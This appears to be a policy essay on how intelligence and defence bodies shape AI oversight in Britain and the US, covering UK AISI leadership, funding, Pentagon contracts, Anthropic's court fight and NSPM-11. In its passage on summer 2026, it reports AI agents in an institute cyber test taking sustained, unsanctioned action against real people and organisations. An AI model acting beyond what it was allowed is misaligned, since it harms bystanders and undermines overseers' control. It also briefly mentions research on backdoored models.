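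Security agencies may want different things from an oversight body than AI companies do. A company that faces a test generally wants a lenient result, but GCHQ does not sell frontier models and has no obvious reason to want UK AISI to go easy on one. It might want early access to results, more work on hacking, or silence about a particular weakness. A study of GCHQ's influence would therefore have to examine which risks the institute chose to test, what it held back and how long it took to publish. Nobody appears to have done such a study for any AI oversight body.

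deHaan and colleagues looked at a smaller set of SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and found no systematic difference in how their cases ended. This is mild evidence against the idea that people always serve their former employers. But these lawyers handled cases assigned to them, and the head of an institute has much more say over what the institute works on.

### Adam Beaumont at UK AISI

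In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director of UK AISI. He had worked in government since 2007 and, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*, had run an AI research lab and helped lead the response to major terrorist incidents. The public learned of the appointment from *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, an article on the news site Transformer that was already in preparation when the institute confirmed the news.

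When the UK AI Security Institute appointed an intelligence agency official as director, reporters read it as a change of direction. Transformer wrote that the appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called it a further step towards security and defence and away from safety. Both were predictions made within weeks of his arrival.

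The institute's blog offers a rough way to check them. The table counts posts on the AISI blog whose title or one-line summary contains "cyber" in any form. Some posts have no date, so their place in the list determines their period. The count leaves out two posts from the weeks around the change of director in 2026.

| Period | Director | Posts | Mentioning "cyber" | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
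| October 2024 to September 2025 | Ilott, with Beaumont arriving at the end | 30 | 3 | Joint tests with the US institute, safeguards, election information |
| October 2025 to 19 February 2026 | Beaumont | 18 | 0 | Persuasion, child abuse imagery, productivity at work, alignment grants |
| 20 February to 23 July 2026 | Beaumont | 27 | 11 | Flattery by chatbots, sabotage of safety research, human oversight |
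| 28 September to 26 October 2026 | de Zoete | 7 | 0 | Biological tools, alignment failures, safer testing |

Cyber posts became much more common under Beaumont, but only after about five months. Research takes time, so he may have commissioned the work when he arrived. The models' capabilities explain the increase at least as well. In spring 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and each completed one of its multi-step simulated cyber-attacks. The institute would have wanted to write about that under any director. The final row covers too little to show a reversal, and one of its seven posts describes a model that carried out simulated attacks on software suppliers, which is effectively cyber work.

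AISI's stated priorities changed less than its output. It puts cyber misuse at the top of its list of risks. It first published its research agenda in May 2025, some months before its new director, Beaumont, arrived, and had changed its name before that. In *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), he credited the institute with a "clearer, more focused remit" and listed exercises with national security partners among its achievements. He gave as much space to a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants and to the institute's work on alignment. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's main publication that winter, describes its tests as covering areas "critical to national security and public safety", but those tests dated back to November 2023.

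Beaumont's personal influence is more likely to show in the institute's links with GCHQ. In 2026 the institute published work on cyber defence that it had shared with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. It had also worked with the centre on an article about reporting flaws in AI safeguards, published on 2 September 2025. That article must have been under way before he took over, so he inherited the relationship, though he may have strengthened it.

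In summer 2026, around the time Beaumont left, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It explained that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see what the models could do. A director from an intelligence agency might be expected to keep such embarrassing news quiet, so the disclosure is evidence against a general habit of secrecy. However, an institute can be open about its own mistakes and still withhold a finding that matters to GCHQ.

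In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that he was going back to a previous position there. If GCHQ had kept a job open for him, he was in effect on loan and had the usual reasons to stay on good terms with the agency. No public evidence suggests that he did GCHQ a favour while he was away.

Ministers replaced Beaumont with Henry de Zoete, who had been a political adviser and the digital director of the Vote Leave campaign before he founded a consumer technology company (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). De Zoete had also helped to set up the institute. Its new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had led its research unit's testing teams, according to his official biography (*Nate Burnikell*). By November the institute was describing both men as its directors. Beaumont's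 predecessor, Oliver Ilott, had worked in the prime minister's private office. Beaumont's GCHQ career was therefore the exception among the people who have run UK AISI.

The dates alone don't show what effect he had, because too much else changed. The technology secretary and the minister responsible for the institute both changed at about the time he arrived. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had just taken on a second job as the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

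### American moves between government and AI companies

In the United States, people move mostly from security institutions to AI companies. OpenAI has Paul Nakasone on its board and hired Sasha Baker, a former acting under secretary of defence for policy, and Katrina Mulligan, a former chief of staff to the Army secretary, for its national security work. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council.

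Companies have several reasons to make such hires. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, a study of company appointments, found that firms hire between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators after the rules that apply to them become markedly stricter. A firm facing stricter rules needs somebody who understands them, and may also want help getting them relaxed. AI companies have another motive, because the Pentagon is both a customer and a source of rules. None of these people tests models for the government, so they would affect oversight indirectly, through what their employers agree to or resist.

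The Army also commissioned four technology leaders as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve in June 2025, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. They serve part time, advise on modernising the Army and keep their civilian jobs.

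Some of the detachment's members work for companies that sell to the armed forces, so the obvious worry is procurement. The concern for AI safety is less direct. An executive who helps decide what a company releases now also holds a military rank, and may come to share the Army's impatience for new tools. The executive could equally teach the Army where those tools fail. No decision about a model's safety has been traced to the detachment, whose job does not include testing models.

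The clearest case of a revolving door at the American testing centre is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, who later joined Anthropic. She had previously worked on economic policy in the White House. She left the institute in February 2025, just after the change of president and four months before it became CAISI. While she was director, the institute signed its testing agreement with Anthropic and, with its British counterpart, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

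Her move superficially resembles those of the patent examiners, since she joined a company whose product her agency had examined. But there is no evidence of leniency, and the joint test did not give Anthropic any approval it needed. Her departure also weakens the simple account that security officials took over the American institute. The arrival of a new president with different views on regulation is enough to explain the institute's new leadership and name.

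### Advisers who brought AI safety into government

People have also carried ideas the other way, from AI safety research into government and its security institutions. In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to spend a year or two in government. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI and was backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Horizon had placed fellows in congressional offices that were drafting AI rules, and in the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

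Critics told Politico that the fellows were steering Washington's attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some added that the remedies, such as licences for powerful models, would protect the leading companies from competition, and that Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that fellows worked for the offices that hosted them. This reply addresses the concern about favouritism better than the concern that fellows' own views shape policy. A fellow who follows every instruction may still be the only person in the office who knows about AI, and the fellow's view of what matters will then strongly influence the office's work.

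In December 2023, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research organisation that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including the requirement that developers of very powerful models report to the government. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND defended its role as part of its normal work of giving officials research and advice. Officials had wanted the help and were free to reject it.

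RAND's president, Jason Matheny, is hard to place in either the security world or the AI safety world. He previously directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research programme and worked on technology and national security at the White House. He was also known for his concern about catastrophic risks and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. When someone with this background recommends tests for biological weapons, the question of which world the idea came from may have no answer. The same is true of institutions. A Pentagon office that has hosted a Horizon fellow might press for more work on loss of control, and an observer who counted only the Pentagon's ties would attribute that pressure to the military.

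### Do overseers need people from the security agencies?

One argument for hiring from security agencies is that some of the worst things a frontier model could do, such as helping to build a weapon or break into a power network, depend on an enemy's abilities and intentions, which agency staff study for a living. Critics can answer that much of this knowledge is available elsewhere. UK AISI worked with Irregular, a private security company, to study how computing budgets affect hacking tests, and according to Beaumont's own review of 2025, a project with another firm, Grey Swan, found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. Outsiders can evidently supply much of the technical skill, but they are less likely to know what a particular foreign service is currently trying to do.

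Supporters reply that this last part is classified, so an oversight body needs staff with security clearances. That seems right for at least some posts, but a chemist or a machine learning researcher can hold a clearance without ever having worked for GCHQ. Clearances also give security officials a say in who may do the work, and they make it harder to recruit foreigners, which matters to an institute whose staff, according to Beaumont, come from around the world. Cleared staff may learn things that they can never publish or use openly in an argument.

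Another claim is that a colleague who has done the job is much more useful than documents and briefings. Experienced officers know which reports to distrust and whom to ask, and agency staff may speak more freely to someone from their own agency. Secondments and joint exercises could provide some of this knowledge and access without putting an agency official in charge, as the institute's earlier work with the National Cyber Security Centre suggests. A senior security title also does not guarantee the experience. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became known for his work in securities law.

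The argument's last premise, which has the least evidence behind it, is that the benefit of this knowledge outweighs the harm from any bias that comes with it. The SEC lawyers who arrived from private firms behaved much like their colleagues, and no public evidence shows that Beaumont steered UK AISI in GCHQ's favour. But a shared outlook is hard to notice for the people who hold it, especially if everyone senior has the same one. The danger is therefore smaller when a former intelligence officer works alongside people who have a different outlook and the authority to overrule the officer.

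The case for hiring some former security staff is therefore much stronger than the case for putting them in charge. An oversight body could let them design cyber tests and have someone else decide how to prioritise those tests against other work. It could also keep staff off matters that involve a recent or likely future employer, as CAISI did when Paul Christiano agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters. Long bans on changing jobs are riskier. Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found the strongest evidence of favours, warn that such bans can deter talented people from joining. That matters here because few people know both how frontier models work and how states attack each other's networks.

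## Budgets, research grants and defence contracts

Security institutions can also influence AI oversight with money, even where none of their people sit on a board or change jobs. They can fund an oversight body or the researchers whose work it relies on, or buy from the companies whose models it tests. The body's accounts show only who pays it, so information about the research grants and sales has to come from other sources.

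### What the British and American institutes cost

UK AISI's money comes from a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing work. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million for those four years comes from the budget for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing and adopting AI. In October 2026, the Treasury added another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It grouped this with spending on cyber defence and biosecurity, and the security minister helped to announce it.

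None of these figures includes a contribution from a defence ministry or intelligence agency. There could still be one, since Britain publishes its intelligence agencies' spending only as a combined total. Help in kind, such as a seconded officer or the use of a secure building, would not appear as income either. But the institute can pay its staff without money from GCHQ. If the two stopped working together, the institute would lose expertise and information, which might badly hurt its cyber testing but would not close the institute.

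AI companies are a more visible source of outside money. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, a research fund worth more than £27 million in total. OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving a new government AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. UK AISI tests both companies' models, so the public evidence gives more reason to ask about money from developers than money from GCHQ.

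The American centre is much smaller. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research in the 2026 financial year, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11 million and the administration's request for the following year at $28 million. The extra money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysis of leading Chinese models. It would also promote America's "marketplace dominance", an aim in tension with testing American products impartially.

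The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. The administration wanted to expand the testing centre while shrinking the civilian agency that houses it. Congress was still considering the request in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill that month to give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding.

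The American figures don't show a defence or intelligence share either. But a centre with $11 million can hardly build its own classified facilities or hire many specialists in foreign cyber operations, and it already carries out some assessments with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A small civilian budget may make an overseer more dependent on security institutions than a grant from them would, because it has to use their facilities and specialists when it cannot afford its own.

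### How military money changed physics and oceanography

Historians have argued for decades about how military funding affects research. The best-known case is American physics after the Second World War. By the late 1940s, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made nuclear weapons, supplied nearly all federal funding for university research in the physical sciences.

In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), the historian Paul Forman argued that this money turned physicists towards devices and techniques that the armed forces could use, while they believed they were still following their own curiosity. One of his main examples is the maser, the forerunner of the laser, which Charles Townes built at Columbia University in a laboratory that the armed services funded. Townes had the idea in 1951 while he was in Washington for a meeting of a Navy-sponsored committee on generating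 very short radio waves. Nobody ordered him to invent the maser, but the Navy's interest in short waves led him to spend a good deal of time thinking about them.

Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that physics is what physicists do, and that Forman was comparing it with a pure version nobody could describe. He also pointed out that physicists had helped create the system of military research, and that the armed forces supported a wide range of work, some with no obvious military use.

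Kevles is right that there was no pure physics to return to. But Forman's argument can still hold with a more modest comparison, between what physicists studied and what the same physicists would have studied if a civilian foundation had offered them as much money. That comparison makes sense, though it is hard to carry out. Military money may also have enlarged physics as a whole while reducing the share of talent that went into subjects the armed forces ignored, in which case both historians would be partly right.

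Naomi Oreskes found more direct evidence in *Science on a Mission* (2021), a study of American oceanography during the Cold War, when the Navy was the field's main funder. The Navy needed to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, so it paid for research on how sound travels through water and on the shape of the sea floor. The Navy's money produced a great deal of knowledge. For example, it paid for *Alvin*, the small submarine from which scientists first saw hot springs on the deep-sea floor in 1977.

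But the Navy also classified detailed measurements of the sea floor, which kept them from scientists trying to work out how continents move. Several researchers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution rebelled against a director who they thought was letting the Navy's needs dominate, and they lost. Research on marine life received much less attention. In the 1990s, oceanographers proposed to measure the warming of the Pacific by sending loud sounds across it. The public outcry about whales surprised them, which Oreskes connects with decades of treating the ocean mainly as something that carries sound.

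Oreskes could point to measurements that researchers were not allowed to see and to arguments that particular people lost, so she did not need to imagine a whole alternative science. The same kinds of evidence would help with AI safety. Historians could look for proposals a funder turned down, results it restricted, and subjects researchers dropped when no other funder would support them.

### Security money in AI safety research and think tanks

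Security institutions have funded AI safety research for years, though often not under that name. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced it would spend more than $2 billion on its AI Next programmes. Most of this was for wider AI research, but the aims included making systems more robust and easier to explain. Another DARPA programme, GARD, funded defences against inputs designed to fool a model. The intelligence agencies' equivalent, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI on detecting "backdoors", hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. NIST built the tests for TrojAI years before the testing centre existed.

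These programmes mostly concern adversaries, but their results can be useful to others. For example, a method that finds a planted backdoor might also help to find harmful behaviour that a model learned by accident. Neither government appears to publish a total for what its security institutions spend on AI safety research, so the proportion of the field they support is unclear.

The imbalance between defence and civilian budgets could matter more than any single grant. British defence research spending will rise from £1.7 billion in 2025/26 to £2.4 billion in 2028/29, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. In the same article, the head of the National Centre for Universities and Business warned that the increase would affect the kinds of projects that receive funding. The 2028/29 figure is forty times what the science department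 had planned for UK AISI that year. Few people can do AI safety research, so a new defence project may take researchers away from other work instead of adding to the total.

Funders that are not security institutions can also encourage security research. UK AISI launched a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, and the UK government described the fund's focus as areas "critical to the UK's national security". This gave applicants a reason to describe their work in those terms.

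Think tanks matter because overseers and ministers use their reports. In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, examined the funding of 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks. They found that the US government had given the think tanks at least $1.49 billion since 2019, including about $1.4 billion to RAND. Defence contractors had given more than $34 million, including over $6 million to the Center for a New American Security, whose chief executive, Richard Fontaine, is an Anthropic trustee.

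These sums cover all of the think tanks' work, of which AI is a small part. Some of the best-known research on AI and security has different kinds of backers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded RAND's work on AI and biosecurity. A think tank's interest in AI weapons or cyber-attacks could therefore come from a military sponsor, a foundation worried about catastrophes, or its own staff.

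### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, is the clearest British example of a research body whose funder changed its direction. It is a charity and does not oversee frontier models, but it researches AI safety and advises public bodies. It had a defence and security programme with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence long before the events of 2025.

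In 2024 the UK government awarded the Alan Turing Institute £100 million over five years. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, that defence and national security should become the core of its work. He called for closer relationships with the security agencies and suggested a change of leadership. He also said the government might review the institute's longer-term funding the following year. The institute depended on that money, so it was under strong pressure to comply.

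In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They criticised the institute's leadership, governance and internal culture, and warned that it might collapse if the government withdrew its funding. The chief technology officer had already left that year, and the chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September. In 2026 the institute appointed a new chief executive from His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which designs and builds equipment for the security services.

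The institute had a new focus and new leaders within a year of a funder asking for them, which makes the minister's influence look strong. But some of the change had begun before Kyle wrote. Staff had expressed a lack of confidence in the leadership in 2024, and the institute was already closing projects and planning redundancies, so Innes might have left without the letter. The choice of her successor is harder to explain without it, because an institute free to choose its own direction would have had no particular reason to recruit from the security services.

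A civilian minister used the funding as leverage, and nobody has shown that GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence asked him to. His department also funds UK AISI, which has even less protection because it is part of the department. A minister who wanted the institute to concentrate on security would therefore not need to threaten its funding.

### The Pentagon as a customer

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI for national security. In July it announced contracts with the same limit for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Pentagon could spend much less than these limits. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

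When a security institution buys an AI model, it encounters the company's safety rules as a customer, and it can see the same behaviour differently from a safety tester. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, and found that it refused some requests. The agency considered the refusals a fault and Anthropic worked with it to remove them, although a safety tester who asked similar questions about diseases might have counted them as a success.

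The Pentagon had fewer problems of this kind because it used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of AI to kill without human control.

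### The two uses that Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into every contract for AI services.

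Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous warfare. He argued that AI can combine information about Americans on a scale that existing surveillance law was not written for, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. His objection to autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability, since Anthropic's tests suggested that Claude could not yet do it safely. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

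Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might expose the government to sabotage or spying. Although this label would treat Claude as a danger to national security, Hegseth also raised the possibility of making Anthropic provide it without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to supply goods essential to national security.

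Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The department completed a formal designation on 3 March and then ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

This went much further than cancelling a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Like any customer, the Pentagon could refuse to buy a product, but it could also put pressure on many of the supplier's other customers.

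The department explained its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and internal settings. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

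### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war.

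Their final rulings also differed. On 27 August, Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour, but on 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises that judgment and the dissent.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law with a narrow definition of risk | A 2018 supply chain law with a broader definition |
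| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes; a supplier's good intentions do not matter |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes, for criticising the government | No, the reason was its refusal of a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation remains in force |

The difference in definitions partly explains this. The Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. Lin pointed out that just after the designation, Pentagon officials were still trying to reach a deal with Anthropic and wrote "we are very close here." By the time of her judgment, they were discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos. She concluded that the officials did not really fear sabotage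 and wanted to make an example of a critic.

Another disagreement concerned what a developer can do after delivering a model. Anthropic could not turn off Claude Gov remotely or see how the Pentagon used it. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Washington majority replied that Anthropic trains each new version and could change its behaviour then. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such a change (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This argument could apply to any supplier that trains new versions of its models.

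Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

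### NSPM-11

President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy on 5 June 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or prevent its use. A company also cannot make a material change to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

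Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including any work those companies do as subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The policies ban unlawful surveillance and AI that embeds "ideological bias", so a company could in theory lose its contracts over opinions in its model's output.

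It is unclear whether the memorandum's wording covers contractual restrictions like Anthropic's. A promise in a contract gives the supplier no technical means of stopping the system, and Anthropic had none. But a supplier could sue to enforce the promise, or end the contract if the customer broke it, and the government might regard that as preventing use. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum as requiring agencies to end programmes with unauthorised corporate conditions. The doubt may make little practical difference at the Pentagon, which also demands "all lawful uses" in its contracts.

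The rule about changes could affect safety more directly. If a developer discovered that a simple trick made its model reveal how to build a weapon, it could fix the public version immediately but would have to consult the government before making a material change to the military one. This protects soldiers from a system that suddenly behaves differently during an operation, but it could also leave a known weakness in place while officials consider the fix.

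EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the memorandum's plans to update military policy and recruit technical experts. The memorandum also requires the NSA's director and other officials to propose standard methods for testing AI used in national security, so the government will have its own tests as a customer, alongside those of NIST's civilian testing centre.

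### Did purchasing power change any company's safety rules?

Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions on military use after a customer demanded it, and the emails and draft contracts are part of a court record. This is better evidence of influence than exists for any board seat or change of job. The case also shows the limits of purchasing power, because Anthropic gave up the contract, and risked far more, to keep the other two restrictions.

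The evidence is weaker for other companies. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Both received their Pentagon contracts some months later. They may have changed the rules to win such contracts, but they were also responding to competition with China and to a political climate more favourable to military technology. Google cited global competition for leadership in AI when it announced the change.

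OpenAI reached an agreement on classified work within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon could accept limits like Anthropic's, at least when it regarded them as restating existing law. Its main objection may have been to a supplier setting its own limits.

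All these rules concern what customers may do with a model. There appears to be no public evidence that a defence contract has changed how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities or when it releases them. The government applied its strongest pressure on a release, the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models, through its legal powers rather than as a customer.

### Should elected officials or suppliers decide?

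The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters choose a president, who appoints the defence secretary and commands the armed forces, and Congress can question them and cut their budgets, whereas Amodei is unelected. AFPI, a think tank close to the administration, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument would apply even if the company were right, because another supplier might have worse values or might withdraw its model out of sympathy with an enemy.

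There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers restrict how their products are used. Armed forces use products from many suppliers, and a commander cannot stop to check each one's list of permitted uses. Even a small chance that a supplier will interfere could make a system unusable in combat. Hegseth also had reason to worry that if he accepted Anthropic's restrictions, other companies might ask for their own.

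These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons for trying to stop other customers from dealing with Anthropic. Lin accepted that the department is free to buy AI from whomever it likes, and Amodei had already offered to help it switch. A supplier that states its limits before signing a contract leaves the decision with elected officials, who can refuse the terms.

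Developers may also know things that officials do not. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum speed to tell customers what the aircraft can withstand, and no one would call this a veto over military policy. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare is similar, because it was mainly a judgment about what Claude can do reliably. The government's objection applies more strongly to the restriction on mass surveillance. Amodei thought the law had failed to keep up with the technology, but in a democracy Congress normally decides whether to update the law.

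Congress could settle much of the argument by deciding in law which military uses of AI to allow. A statute would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and it would outlast a change of president. The next president can rescind NSPM-11, however, just as Trump used it to rescind his predecessor's memorandum on the same subject.

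## Legal authority and secrecy: who sets the test and who sees the result

Formal authority is a power that a law, an order or a contract gives to an office, such as setting a test or stopping a release. Control of information is the ability to decide who learns what a test contains and how a model performed. An office can have one without the other. A minister who can legally halt a release may depend on an intelligence agency for every fact about the model. A testing centre with no legal powers can still put pressure on a developer by publishing bad results, unless its superiors tell it not to.

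Between 2024 and 2026, the US government gave its security institutions more legal authority over AI testing and more power to keep the results secret. However, officials often acted outside their own written procedures, and the civilian testing centre later regained some of its work.

### The civilian-led arrangement of 2024

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually known as NSM-25, made a civilian office, the US AI Safety Institute, the main point of contact between AI developers and the government. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own. Where appropriate, it would also look at discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The Energy Department, which looks after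 the country's nuclear weapons, took charge of nuclear risks.

The NSA had the narrower task of developing, within 120 days, fast, classified tests of how much a model could help someone carry out cyber-attacks. Every agency that tested a model's safety then had to give the institute its results within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified material allowed. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would tell the developer. The institute also had to send the president a summary of findings at least once a year. Security agencies could therefore run secret tests, but the institute, a civilian office, would collect the results and speak for the government.

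In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to coordinate this work. The institute chaired it, and the members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA, and from several civilian departments. As chair, the institute could set the agenda, but it had few staff and needed the other members' laboratories and classified knowledge, so it may have had less influence in practice than its formal role suggested.

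The institute still depended on voluntary agreements, at first only with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 the government added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The government could therefore stop publishing results without breaching those agreements.

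### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put different offices in charge. Section 3 gives the lead to the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary acting through NIST, but they don't have to follow NIST's advice. *Locked Down*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, traces the Treasury's unusual role to small banks, whose worries about cyber-attacks drew in the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

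The agencies must develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" and must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. NIST is not on this second, shorter list. "Such a determination" clearly covers the threshold, and is usually read as also covering the decision on each model. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, took the passage to mean that the director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the order states only that the agencies will share them "as appropriate".

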